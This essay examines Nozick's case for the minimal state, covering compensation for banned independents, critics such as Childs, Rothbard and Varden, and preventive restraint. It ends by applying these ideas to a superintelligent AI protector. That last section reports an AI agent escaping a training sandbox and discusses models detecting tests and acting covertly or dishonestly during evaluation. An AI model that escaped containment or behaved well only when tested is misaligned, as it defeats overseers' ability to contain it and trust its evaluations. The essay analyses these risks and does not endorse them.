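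The principle of compensation is a good answer to the anarchist who says that the state robs some people to protect others. The labourer gets more than the landowner under the same ban because it leaves him in a worse position, since he cannot afford to replace what it took away. The agency pays him to make up for that disadvantage, not to redistribute wealth, even if its accounts would look much like those of a welfare office.

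Nozick also applies the principle of compensation to liability insurance. Suppose people may forbid others to do certain risky things without insurance. They must then compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. That person can spend the money on insurance and then do those things. The result is in effect public insurance for people who cannot afford their own, and Nozick is surprised to derive it from "solid libertarian moral principles."

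### Will clients leave to collect the subsidy?

Nozick expects few clients to cancel their policies and become independents in order to get protection at a discount. A rich client would get no subsidy, and others would get only enough to make the cheapest policy affordable. Anyone who left would also lose the agency's protection against other independents. As more people left, each would be unprotected against more people, and full membership would become more attractive. Nozick thinks this would keep participation "almost universal".

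This works better once many people have left than at the start. If 980 of 1,000 people are clients, the first client to leave loses protection only against the 20 who are not clients. A labourer who pays the full $600 as a client could save $550 a year by leaving, which may well seem worth the risk.

Roy Childs, whom Rothbard quotes, predicted that the agency would collapse. He argued that it would have to raise its prices to pay the compensation, which would drive some clients to leave. It would then have to compensate them too, raising prices again until only "a few wealthy fanatics" were paying for a much reduced service. Childs overlooks the growing disadvantage of leaving, and Nozick doesn't discuss the rising price for those who stay. Which effect is stronger depends on how many clients are poor and how dangerous the independents are.

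The agency could probably prevent the collapse by cutting its prices for poor clients. If the labourer leaves, it will collect only $50 from him. It would do better to keep him as a full client for $75, provided the wider cover costs little more to supply. But Nozick's argument does not require the agency to offer that discount.

Rothbard also asks how the agency could tell people who would have used self-help from people who would not. Nozick gives no test. A labourer who cancels his policy and says he will now catch his own thieves may be telling the truth, or he may be saying so only to get the subsidy.

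### Varden's dilemma

Varden argues that compensation in Nozick's argument is either unnecessary or used for a purpose that his principles forbid, depending on whom the agency stops.

On the first reading, the dominant agency stops all independents from punishing its clients, including independents whose methods are sound. Varden finds support for this reading in Nozick's remark that self-help might have violated nobody's rights. Compensation then has an obvious purpose, because careful independents are stopped from doing something they were entitled to do. But an agency has only the powers that its clients gave it, so it could have the right to stop a careful independent only if a single client had that right.

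Suppose Anna is a client of the dominant agency. Ben, an independent, uses a panel of neighbours that Anna considers reliable, and Carl reads tea leaves. Anna would have to tell Ben that, because Carl's method is dangerous, Ben may not punish her. Varden objects that Carl has no part in the dealings between Anna and Ben. Risk was supposed to justify the ban, but Ben's method is not risky by Anna's own standards. The compensation is also odd, since Anna offers Ben the use of her agency's procedure, which she wanted him to use all along.

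Roark had made a similar objection two years earlier. He imagines a society of two equal groups that differ in skin colour. Members of one group enforce their rights wrongly 70 per cent of the time, and members of the other, who run the agency, do so 2 per cent of the time. Roark denies that the agency may forbid everyone in the first group to enforce their rights, even if it compensates them. He argues that to restrain a person, the agency must know something relevant about that person, not just about their group.

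On another reading, the agency stops only independents with unreliable methods. Ben can then carry on, but Varden thinks that Carl has no claim to compensation. Her reason is that nobody has a right to punish people by reading tea leaves, so stopping him takes away nothing that was his. Mack comes close to this view in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, where he suggests that if clients have a full right against unreliable procedures, their agency may suppress those procedures without owing compensation. If no compensation is due, Nozick has no argument for moving from the ultraminimal state to the minimal one.

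The first half of the dilemma does not fit Nozick's text. Two pages after the remark that Varden relies on, Nozick limits both the prohibitions and the payments to people with unreliable or unfair procedures. So Anna's agency cannot use Carl as a reason to stop Ben. It may hold Ben off while it finds out how good his panel is, but its reason would then be about Ben's own procedure.

Mack points out that Nozick never says what the agency owes to reliable rivals that it closes or takes control of because they have not sufficiently proved their reliability. Nozick's rule that the agency must fully compensate a reliable enforcer for a delay gives only part of an answer, because permanent closure is very different from a week's delay.

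The second half of the dilemma does fit the text, and some of Nozick's remarks make it harder for him to escape. He says that no one has a right to use a relatively unreliable procedure to decide whether to punish someone. He also compares a person who does so with someone playing Russian roulette on another, and he thinks we owe the roulette player nothing. But he has the agency compensate people who use unreliable procedures for any disadvantage that a delay causes them. So he clearly thinks that a person can lack the right to do something and still have a claim to compensation when others stop him, as the epileptic driver does.

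Mack suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the point of that claim might be to let people replace a cheap, dangerous method with a safe one. Some independents may use risky methods because they cannot afford more careful ones. If the agency bans Carl from using tea leaves and he can't pay for a proper investigation, it leaves him with no way to respond when a client robs him. The subsidy formula fits this explanation well, because it measures the gap between the price of sound protection and what a person can pay, and it gives nothing to a landowner who could have afforded a sound method.

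A critic may still ask why others should pay for that. If a man can't afford brakes for his cart, his neighbours may keep it off the hill, but many people would say they need not buy him brakes. Nozick would presumably say that they must help if the ban leaves him worse placed than normal, as he says of people without insurance. The duty to compensate Carl rests on the same judgement of fairness as the duty to compensate the epileptic driver, and Nozick has no independent argument for it. A reader who rejects that judgement should accept Varden's conclusion that Nozick has not justified the minimal state. But this would not help the anarchist much, because the agency could still stop people like Carl and would owe them nothing.

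### The anarchist whom no payment satisfies

Rothbard has a simpler objection. A committed anarchist might be so horrified to see a state emerge that no amount of money would make up for his distress. Rothbard thinks one such person is enough to defeat Nozick's claim that the state arises without violating anyone's rights.

Under the principle of compensation, the agency owes this anarchist only for the disadvantage that the ban causes him. If a client robs him, he needs someone to catch the thief, and the agency can provide that however he feels about it. The objection would be strong if the agency owed independents full compensation, which is how Varden describes the payment, because no sum would leave this anarchist as well off in his own eyes as he was before the ban.

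Much of the independent's distress is about what other people do with their own rights. His neighbours may hire an agency without his approval, and they owe him nothing if this upsets him. An example from Roark applies here, though he aims it at Nozick's argument about fear. A psychic with a good record announces that a man named Tom is a demon who has come to destroy the world. Nearly everyone is terrified, but Tom is harmless and owes no one compensation for the fear his existence causes. Rothbard takes much the same view of land, saying that latecomers who are worse off because others got there first must put up with it.

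This reply works less well for the distress the anarchist feels because the agency uses force on him. Roark describes an independent who values self-sufficiency above everything else and despises hiring someone to enforce his rights. In a note, he suggests that such a person's life might no longer be worth living if others forced him to let them enforce his rights. Nozick can say that most people live well without catching their own thieves, so this man is no worse off than normal in that respect. That answer is consistent, but it means that the people most distressed by the ban may get no compensation for what distresses them about it.

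### Paid in the service he declined

Childs mocks Nozick's generosity in offering "nothing less than the State" as compensation to people whom the dominant agency forbids to turn to its competitors. He says he would like to reject this offer but can't, because it comes whether he wants it or not. Roark makes the same point more soberly, saying that nobody can compensate people with things they would rather not have. The independent had already declined the agency's protection, but the agency offers it to him as compensation for stopping him from managing without it.

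Nozick says explicitly that independents may decline to pay the fee and go without the agency's protection. An independent who does so is still banned from using his own methods on the agency's clients, so he has neither its protection nor his own means of enforcing his rights against them. Childs's claim that the offer can't be refused is therefore true only of the ban.

The best reply is that the agency could pay the labourer in cash. Nozick does consider this, although Rothbard says he never does. Nozick says that the agency may compensate people in money or in kind, and that if it pays in money it will "almost always" get the money back when they buy a policy, which allows for someone who keeps it. The labourer could spend his $550 on a guard dog and stronger doors, or save it to cover his losses. He would probably be less safe than with a policy, but he would not have to deal with an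 agency he despises.

Nozick does not say whether an independent may insist on cash. He lets the agency compensate in kind if that is cheaper, and the agency has a good reason to prefer compensating in kind. A discount on a policy attracts only people who want the policy, whereas $550 in cash would tempt many clients who have never thought of catching a thief themselves. But if the agency offers only the policy, an independent who refuses it on principle gets nothing.

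## What the dominant agency may not forbid

Nozick limits what the dominant agency may forbid, so an independent who turns down its policy still has some protection from it. The agency may stop him from judging its clients' guilt by reading tea leaves. But it may not run his life, settle his quarrels with other independents or stop him from joining a competitor.

### Powers that no client had

Several of these limits follow from the rule that an agency has only the powers its clients gave it. Nozick says that each of the agency's rights breaks down "without residue" into rights that separate individuals held in the state of nature. People acting together can sometimes do what none of them could do alone, but only if each part of the joint act was something one of them had a right to do. If Ruth may cross one field and Sam the next, together they can get a parcel across both, but their partnership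 gives them no right to cross a third.

For Nozick, a group doesn't gain new rights by being larger. A majority could gain new powers if people had rights of the form "You may do this if 51 percent or 85 percent of the others agree", but he denies that anyone has such rights. If 980 people out of 1,000 want to stop the other 20 from keeping bees, they may do so only if one person acting alone would have had the right to stop them. This is partly why Nozick attacks the principle of fairness, which would give a scheme's members a right over outsiders that no member had before.

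The agency also may not intervene in a quarrel between two independents who both accept the procedure they are using. If one of them objects, the agency may help him, but only because anyone may help an unwilling victim. *Minimal State* adds that the agency does not stop other agencies from using risky procedures on their own clients. Warren wonders whether an organisation that stays out of violent disputes between outsiders can really be a state. Nozick answers that any state could, and should, let people opt out when everyone concerned agrees. He admits that this is harder than it sounds, because a settlement may affect other people. For example, two independents might settle a quarrel by handing over a strip of land that a client also claims.

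The agency also may not restrain people for their own good. Two independents might both be safer in the agency's court, but that gives it no right to force them to use it. On Nozick's view, no individual may forcibly protect a competent neighbour from himself, so clients have no such right to transfer to the agency.

In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, Childs (1977; Spanish translation 1998) accuses Nozick of paternalism because the agency decides for the independent what counts as adequate compensation. Childs is right that the agency makes this judgement. But it bans judging guilt by tea leaves to protect its clients, not to improve the independent's life, and the independent may refuse the protection it offers him.

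### May the agency ban its rivals?

Nozick worries that his argument for restraining independents may justify too many prohibitions. If clients may defend themselves by forbidding risky procedures, perhaps they may also forbid rival agencies. The dominant agency's clients could become less safe if a rival overtook it or several weak agencies united against it. On this reasoning, the agency could stop everyone, including its own clients, from joining another agency.

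The same reasoning would let an independent forbid his neighbours to hire an agency. Locke held that people who join together leave everyone else as free as before. Nozick replies that the others become less secure, because they are less able to defend their rights. He notes that Locke thought it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than that of 100,000 single men. If people had a right to forbid whatever made them less secure, anyone could stop the first agency from forming, and no state could arise.

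Nozick first asks what two people would do if they cared only about their own interests. Suppose Ruth and Sam can each join an agency or stay out, and each can let the other join or try to prevent it. The table gives each outcome's value to Ruth, then to Sam. It combines Nozick's two ways of staying out because they lead to the same outcomes. Nozick warns against taking the exact gaps between the numbers too seriously.

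| | Sam joins and lets Ruth join | Sam joins and tries to stop Ruth | Sam stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth joins and lets Sam join | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 0 |
| Ruth joins and tries to stop Sam | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Ruth stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

The best position is to belong to the dominant agency when the other person has no agency, and the worst is to be that other person. A state of nature in which neither has joined has the value *x*.

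If Sam joins and lets Ruth join, she gets 6 by trying to stop him and 5 by letting him join. If he joins and tries to stop her, she gets 5 by trying to stop him and 4 by letting him join. If he stays out, she gets 10 either way. Staying out would give her 0 if Sam joins and *x* if he doesn't. So as long as *x* is less than 10, she can do no better than to join and try to stop Sam, whatever he does. Sam reasons the same way, so each gets 5.

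If *x* is 3, both are better off than if neither had joined, but if *x* is 7, both are worse off. The second case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does what is individually best and both end up with a result they like less than another they could have reached. Nozick points out that the state would here be the "unfortunate outcome" of such a dilemma, whereas some theorists present it as the solution because it can force people to cooperate. Anyone who tried to force people to stay out of agencies would probably need to join forces with others to succeed, which would amount to forming an agency.

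A population of anarchists might therefore end up with a state even if they all foresaw it, because each gains by joining the dominant agency and no single person's refusal would prevent the state. Nozick makes exceptions for people with unusual motives, such as pacifists who will not support any institution that uses force.

So far the argument assumes that Ruth and Sam ignore morality. Fairness seems to require Ruth to let Sam do whatever she does herself. She might reply that she expects him to try to stop her too, so they are treating each other alike. Nozick calls this reply "fishy", because expecting Sam to do something is different from allowing it, and she is still trying to leave him without an agency. But Ruth can trust herself more than Sam not to abuse a dominant position. Nozick finds this "very messy" and asks instead whether stopping others from joining an agency is wrong in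 itself.

### Dangers already set going

Nozick begins with war. On the usual view, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. He shows that the greater likelihood of an attack in the first case can't fully explain this difference.

Suppose neutral experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a nation building up its army will attack its neighbour within ten years. The neighbour is not entitled to go to war over that risk. But suppose the nation has a new weapon with a 5 per cent chance of conquering the neighbour and a 95 per cent chance of doing nothing. It has committed itself to using the weapon in a week, and the countdown has started. In this case the neighbour may attack, or threaten to attack unless the nation dismantles the weapon within two days. Nozick thinks self-defence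 would also be justified if the nation were spinning a roulette wheel with only a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of war.

Once the wheel is spinning, the nation need do nothing more for the harm to occur, whereas a nation that is arming must still decide to attack. Having a larger army may make that decision more likely, but the nation has not made it yet and may never make it.

Nozick considers several principles that would capture this difference. The strictest would let people step in only once the wrongdoer has passed the last clear point at which he could reverse his final wrong decision. The most permissive would let them forbid any wrong decision and the acts based on it, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision. Nozick does not choose between them, because even the most permissive one would not let the dominant agency forbid rival agencies. Starting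 or strengthening an agency is not wrong in itself, and it harms no one unless somebody later decides to do wrong. Beating a person because of a tea-leaf reading, however, already puts innocent people in danger, so the dominant agency may forbid it. It may not forbid an independent to own tea leaves or make friends with other independents.

A rival that builds up its strength as part of a plan to attack is not protected, because it has already decided to do wrong. A commander who has ordered an attack has done his part, even though the attack still depends on his soldiers obeying. Nozick also denies that someone who persuades others to do wrong must escape responsibility because those others made the final choice. "Responsibility is not a bucket" that empties as people receive their shares, he argues, so two people who commit a murder together may each receive the full punishment.

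This distinction answers part of Warren's complaint that Nozick treats raising the chance of a crime as aggression. If Warren's robbers are only meeting for pizza and have not decided on a crime, Nozick's principle protects them too. Warren and Nozick still disagree about people like the epileptic driver, who may cause harm without deciding to do wrong.

### When waiting is dangerous

A dominant agency might object that it can't safely wait. If it has a right to act only once a rival decides to do wrong, the rival may by then have grown too strong to resist.

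Nozick replies that if the rival has good reasons for growing and has not committed itself to any wrong, "it is not absurd to hold" that others must leave it alone, even if doing so weakens them later. His reply to this serious objection is cautious, and he acknowledges that he is not providing the theory that would explain why his distinction matters. But anyone who treats rights as side constraints should expect to accept some danger. On that view, an agency may not cripple an honest rival to prevent a war the rival has not chosen, just as an official may not punish an innocent person to prevent a riot.

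If growing strength justified an attack, the dominant agency would also be in danger. It is already stronger than anyone else, so the rival could attack it first. Each side would then have a reason to strike before the other did.

In a note, Nozick imagines a nation that forbids its neighbour to arm, absorbs it and claims that the protection it now gives the neighbour's citizens compensates them. He leaves the reader to explain why this excuse fails. The best answer is probably that the principle of compensation applies only when people forbid something dangerous enough to justify a ban. Arming for self-defence does not meet that condition, so the nation had no right to forbid it, whatever compensation it offered. For the same reason, the dominant agency can't justify closing a reliable rival by giving the rival's customers cheap policies.

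### Confining dangerous people

Nozick applies the same distinction to *preventive restraint*, by which he means any restriction imposed on people to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. Examples include curfews, gun control laws and making someone report to an official every week. The most extreme form is preventive detention, which means locking someone up because others predict he will commit a crime.

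He can't reject such restraints merely because they fall on people who might never harm anyone. The ban on private punishment also restrains such people, and he thinks every legal system with such a ban relies on preventive reasons. The test is again whether the harm depends on a wrong decision the person has not yet made. If it does, others may not restrain him, though they perhaps may if he can't make such decisions and is more like a machine already in motion. Gun control would often fail this test, since most gun owners can choose not to shoot anyone, though the risk of accidents is a separate matter.

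Even when restraint is permissible, the public must compensate the person for the disadvantages the restraint imposes. Nozick thinks it would be almost impossible to compensate someone who is locked up. The public might have to provide a fenced and guarded resort with hotels and recreational facilities. It could charge him up to what he normally spent on rent and food, but not if confinement prevented him from earning an income comparable to his old one. If outsiders tried to get themselves sent there, that would show the place was more than good enough. Nozick describes such resorts to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose building them, and he doubts that luxury could make up for having to live among other dangerous people.

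A poor farming village might be unable to pay for anything like this. Nozick says it may still restrain a dangerous person, but the other villagers must give up enough to bring their own position down to about his, so that he does not bear the whole burden.

Nozick gives two reasons why the public shouldn't have to hire dangerous people to accept restraint. The first is the answer he gave about the epileptic driver. The second is that each dangerous person would have a monopoly, since nobody else can sell his agreement to be restrained. The exception is when the public only wants to bring the total danger below some level. If restraining six of ten dangerous people would be enough, the ten would have some reason to compete on price.

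Nozick thinks it is correct to compensate a prohibited person only for disadvantages, because the person is dangerous but might never have hurt anyone. He denies that this is just a compromise between full compensation and none. He thinks both considerations matter, but he does not say how to weigh the danger against the chance that no one would have been hurt.

Nozick concludes that there is "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint. His exception for people who cannot make decisions weakens this conclusion, because an agency that wanted to confine a troublesome independent could claim that he was incapable of deciding not to do wrong. Nozick offers no test of this incapacity, and a high predicted chance of crime would not establish it.

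### Can the minimal state be undone?

Childs argues that the minimal state could turn back into anarchy by a series of steps that violate nobody's rights. Suppose a new agency copies the state's procedures exactly and invites the state's officials to observe all its work. The state can hardly call these procedures too risky without condemning its own. It also has no right to close the new agency merely because the agency might grow.

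Nozick accepts that other agencies may enter the market, win clients and try to replace the dominant one. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, adds that a newcomer could get a foothold by buying a strip of land, and that stopping the sale would violate the owner's rights. Warren points out that the dominant agency may not shield its clients from a rival's procedure if it considers that procedure safe, which threatens even its de facto monopoly.

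Childs thinks that competitors could draw clients away by undercutting the state, which has to compensate independents, but the saving would be small. In the earlier example, compensation added only $10 to a policy that cost at least $600. A rival that stops tea-leaf readers from punishing its clients would also owe the readers compensation for any disadvantage this causes them. Avoiding compensation would therefore let a rival charge less than the state only if it offered less protection or failed to pay what it owed.

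However, the state can't count on absorbing the newcomer. In Nozick's story, clients moved to the agency that won the most fights, but two agencies with identical procedures would seldom disagree about who was guilty and so would have little to fight about. An article on Mises Wire also objects that Nozick stops the movement of clients at an arbitrary point. He needs people to keep joining the winner until it is dominant, yet he needs a substantial number to remain outside. If the winner doesn't attract those independents, it may not attract the clients of competing agencies either.

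The result might be several agencies that agree on how to settle disputes. Davidson compares them to telephone companies that connect one another's calls but still compete for customers. Childs calls this a "market legal system", in which rules arise from dealings between separate firms rather than being designed and imposed by a state. For example, two agencies might choose an arbitrator by drawing names from a hat. Nozick could still call the agencies a state if they jointly enforced one list of acceptable procedures against independents. Otherwise, Childs would be right that anarchy had returned.

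In *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, Cofone (2013) defends Nozick against Childs by treating security as a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it. He also treats the growth of the state as a Paretian process, in which some people gain and nobody loses. Neither idea fits Nozick's principles well. Nozick denies that enjoying a benefit obliges people to help produce it, and the agency would not gain a right to ban an honest competitor because security is a public good. The growth of the state may not be Paretian, because the agency compensates independents only for their disadvantages, which may leave some worse off by their own standards.

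Childs also asks what would keep the agency within its limits. It is a private firm with no constitution, elections or separation of powers, and it interprets its own contracts. Its clients might value rivals as a check on it, but the agency decides whether those rivals are reliable. Childs complains that Nozick trusts the people who run the state to do their moral duty but doesn't trust competing agencies to do the same. Davidson wonders whether criminals could take over the state by buying it. Nozick can say that an agency would be wrong to suppress honest rivals, but nothing in his account would prevent it from doing so.

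Even if the minimal state could dissolve without wronging anyone, this would not show that it was illegitimate while it lasted. Two farmers may combine their farms and divide them again ten years later without doing wrong either time. A single legitimate state, even a temporary one, is enough to answer the anarchist.

Childs's copycat agency brings back the dilemma he put to Rand in 1969. Nozick has a reply when the competitor's procedures are dangerous, but if they are as good as the state's own, his principles require the state to leave the competitor alone, even if it takes most of the state's clients. Rothbard's main complaint was that states suppress honest rivals, and a state that kept to Nozick's limits would not do so.

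## Which refusers a superintelligent protector could restrain

A minimal state that kept to Nozick's limits could lose its clients to an honest rival at any time. Several writers on advanced AI have imagined protectors with a far more secure position, and people who build AI disagree about whether anyone should create one.

### Proposals for a protector

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines the term as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government or an AI system could be a singleton, and the definition leaves open whether a singleton would be good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes an AI "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, from an "oracle", which only answers questions, and a "genie", which carries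 out one command and waits for the next. A superintelligent protector would be a sovereign, because it would have to keep protecting people without waiting for orders.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent sovereign should act on the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He thought the sovereign should be much readier to stop people from doing something they would regret than to push them towards a goal they could not understand.

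On this proposal, a refuser's better-informed self might accept the protection that she now declines. Nozick could not treat that as consent. He jokes later in the book that even tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on", though it depends on something the person did. The refuser has done nothing that implies agreement, and she has in fact said no.

Some people who work on AI take seriously the idea of trusting an AI's values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered the choice between the extrapolated volition of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model and that of a median human to be close, and would probably pick Claude's. But evhub remained very worried about more capable systems.

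The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested something more modest in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would work to end disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent system. Goertzel also wanted it to avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, but this would do little to protect a refuser whose restraint most people would support.

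In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They also warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

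A refuser could lose her freedom even if humanity stayed in control of a superintelligence. A majority with full control could use it to override her, while a protector that nobody controlled might leave her alone. The anarchist asks what anyone, human or machine, may do to her.

Nobody appears to have published an application of Nozick's argument about independents to a superintelligent protector. The one below rests on his principles, not on anything he concluded about AI, and assumes that nearly everyone has freely become a client. If a company simply switched the protector on and let it govern, no clients would have transferred any rights to it, and it would fail at the second of Nozick's seven steps.

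The protector might claim extra rights because it is so much more intelligent. Nozick considers a similar claim when he discusses animals. He imagines beings from another planet who pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists find in humans, and then fourteen more that they cannot explain to us. These beings claim that they may sacrifice us for their own well-being. Nozick also describes a moral hierarchy in which a being may be sacrificed for higher beings but not for others at its own level, and he wonders whether humans might occupy that position.

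Nozick leaves the matter open, but even this hierarchy would not justify a protector in overriding a refuser for its clients' benefit. The clients are human too, so the protector would be sacrificing one person for others at the same level.

### Three refusers

People could decline the protector's services in very different ways.

| Refuser | What the refuser does | Premise that applies | What the protector may forbid |
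|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Lives on a remote farm and keeps to herself | An agency has only the powers its clients had | Nothing, while she endangers no client |
| Greta | Punishes clients who wrong her, by her own methods | Anyone may resist an unreliable or unproven procedure | Unreliable procedures, and others until she shows that they are reliable |
| Owen | Builds a rival AI | Others may not forbid an act merely because it could make a later wrong easier | Steps that could do serious harm without a further wrong decision |

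Ida grows her own food and wants nothing to do with the protector. It may offer her its services, but no client ever had a right to tax her, move her or make her accept help, so the protector has no such right either. If Ida refuses treatment for a disease that the protector could cure in an afternoon, the protector must accept her refusal. Goertzel's AI nanny could likewise offer everyone a longer life, but it would have no right to make Ida accept one.

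The protector might still pressure Ida without using force. All its clients could refuse to trade with her. On Nozick's account, a person with few options still chooses voluntarily if the people who limited those options had a right to act as they did. But clients could also buy all the land around the farm and refuse to let her cross it. Nozick notes in a footnote that one person could trap another this way, and that a theory that allows private ownership of every road must deal with the problem. A superintelligence that wanted Ida to give in could arrange many such purchases, each innocent on its own. If she needs a right of way to avoid becoming a prisoner, the protector is not permitted to help its clients deny her one.

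Greta is the refuser most like Nozick's independents. A client has stolen her cow, and she intends to find and punish the thief herself. The protector may treat her as the dominant agency may treat an independent, which includes making her wait while it investigates. But a superintelligence might finish in minutes an investigation that would take a human agency months, so it would have little excuse for keeping her waiting.

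Owen thinks the protector has too much power and starts building an AI to compete with it. Goertzel's nanny would have to stop him if his system threatened its mission, and Bostrom's singleton could stop him by definition. On Nozick's principles, the protector may have that ability but would wrong Owen by using it against him if he competed honestly, so a singleton that respected everyone's rights might not remain a singleton for long.

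But an AI, unlike an army, might do harm that nobody decided on. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. So an AI can be dangerous before anyone decides to release it. If Owen's next training run has a serious chance of ending that way, it resembles Nozick's spinning roulette wheel, and the protector may stop it. But the protector may not stop him from buying computers, hiring engineers or running small experiments that pose no such risk.

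Owen might reply that his AI is an agent, so any harm would depend on a wrong decision it has not yet made, and that people may have children even though some grow up to be murderers. The comparison is weak because parents do not usually create someone who could overpower everybody else before anyone had time to respond. If the AI cannot make responsible decisions, Owen's reply fails because he has started a dangerous machine. Nozick's principles do not settle how to treat an artificial agent that *can* make responsible decisions. The more plausible view is that Owen does something dangerous by starting a system he cannot contain, even if it would share the blame for what it did next.

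If Owen may not train a powerful AI without good reason to think he can contain it, the people who built the protector also needed good reason to think they could contain it. Owen is entitled to ask what their reason was.

AI companies are free to agree to limit their own systems. OpenAI argues, in Constantin's account, that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. That is a good reason for labs to sign, but Nozick denies that people may force an outsider to follow a scheme merely because it would work better if he did. Owen has not signed, so only the danger of his own work could justify stopping him. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed, or what would happen to one that did not.

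### Would greater accuracy rule out human courts?

Suppose Greta takes her case to a panel of neighbours about as reliable as an American court in a capital murder trial. *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often such courts convict innocent people. Of 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated by the end of 2004.

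That figure is too low, because many of the others had left death row for ordinary prison sentences, after which few people kept looking for mistakes in their cases. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. They estimated that at least 4.1 per cent would eventually have been exonerated if all had remained under threat of execution. Capital trials are unusual, so this is not an error rate for courts in general, but it gives the argument a realistic number.

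Suppose the protector's error rate is a hundredth of that, or 0.041 per cent. Under the neighbourhood rule, people must tolerate procedures about as risky as their own but may forbid much riskier ones. Is the risk of Greta's panel close enough to the protector's that the protector must tolerate the panel?

The answer depends on how one measures the distance. Let *h* be the human error rate and *s* the protector's. Then

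*h* / *s* = 100, but *h* − *s* ≈ 4.06 percentage points.

In the earlier example, the agency had an error rate of 2 per cent and the tea leaves had one of 60 per cent, which is 30 times as high, or 58 points higher. Greta's panel is further from the protector than the tea leaves were from the agency if we use the ratio of error rates, but it is fairly close if we use the gap. The two measures diverge further as the protector improves, because the ratio can increase without limit, while the gap can never be larger than the panel's own error rate. Nozick gives no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

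On a strict reading of the rule, the protector may forbid every human court. The best argument for this reading starts from Nozick's own reason for tolerance, that honest people weigh wrongful convictions and crime differently. A superintelligence might reduce both. In the town of 10,000, the moderate court each year punished 10 innocent people and left 110 victims of crime. A protector that punished one innocent person every ten years and left 20 victims a year would be better for both the person who dreads a false conviction and the old man who is terrified of burglars. Their disagreement would no longer be a reason to tolerate the human court.

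On a lenient reading, a careful human court stays permissible even when a far better judge becomes available. No client had a right to forbid such a court before the protector existed, and hiring a better judge cannot have given him one. The strict reading also has the odd result that an update to the protector's software could take away Greta's right to use her panel, although nothing about the panel had changed.

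A defender of the strict reading can answer that standards of care change. Operating with unwashed hands was normal practice for a surgeon in 1800 but would be reckless today. Nozick's epistemic principle supports this reply, since it requires people to make sure of someone's guilt from the best position they could feasibly be in. If Greta can learn what the protector has found just by asking, she is not in that position until she asks.

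This gives Greta a good reason to consult the protector, but does not oblige her to obey it. The protector works for the man she accuses, so she may reasonably check what it tells her. A duty to consult would also leave her with the final decision, which a ban would take away. The lenient reading therefore fits Nozick's theory better, as long as Greta has to consider evidence she can easily get.

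In most cases the protector would not have to judge Greta's panel. Human agencies judge procedures because they do not know which clients are guilty. Suppose people like Greta set out to punish 1,000 clients, 41 of whom are innocent. A ban on human courts would stop all 1,000 attempts, including the 959 against guilty people. A protector that could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly could defend the 41 innocent clients and let the others face punishment. A protector accurate enough to make human courts look dangerous would therefore have little need for a general ban on them.

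### Can anyone show that the protector is reliable?

Everyone has a right to be shown that a procedure is reliable before somebody uses it on them. Greta could demand this of the protector if a client accused her of theft, or if the protector rejected her evidence and relied on its own.

Part of the demonstration would be easy, because examiners could give the protector thousands of staged cases whose answers they already knew. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.041 per cent would therefore take about 7,300 cases without an error.

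But a perfect score would only show how the system performs on tests, and a dishonest system could do very well when it knows it is being tested. Greta also needs to know that it will judge honestly when the verdict affects its own power and when it can tell that nobody is checking.

Current AI companies face a version of this problem. Anthropic's models are far less capable than a superintelligence, and its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. Misalignment means behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than it believes. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had raised the problem of test awareness in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic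 also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

METR's October review shows that such evidence falls far short of what Greta would need. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A superintelligent protector would not have limited capabilities, so the main reason for reassurance about today's models would not apply to it.

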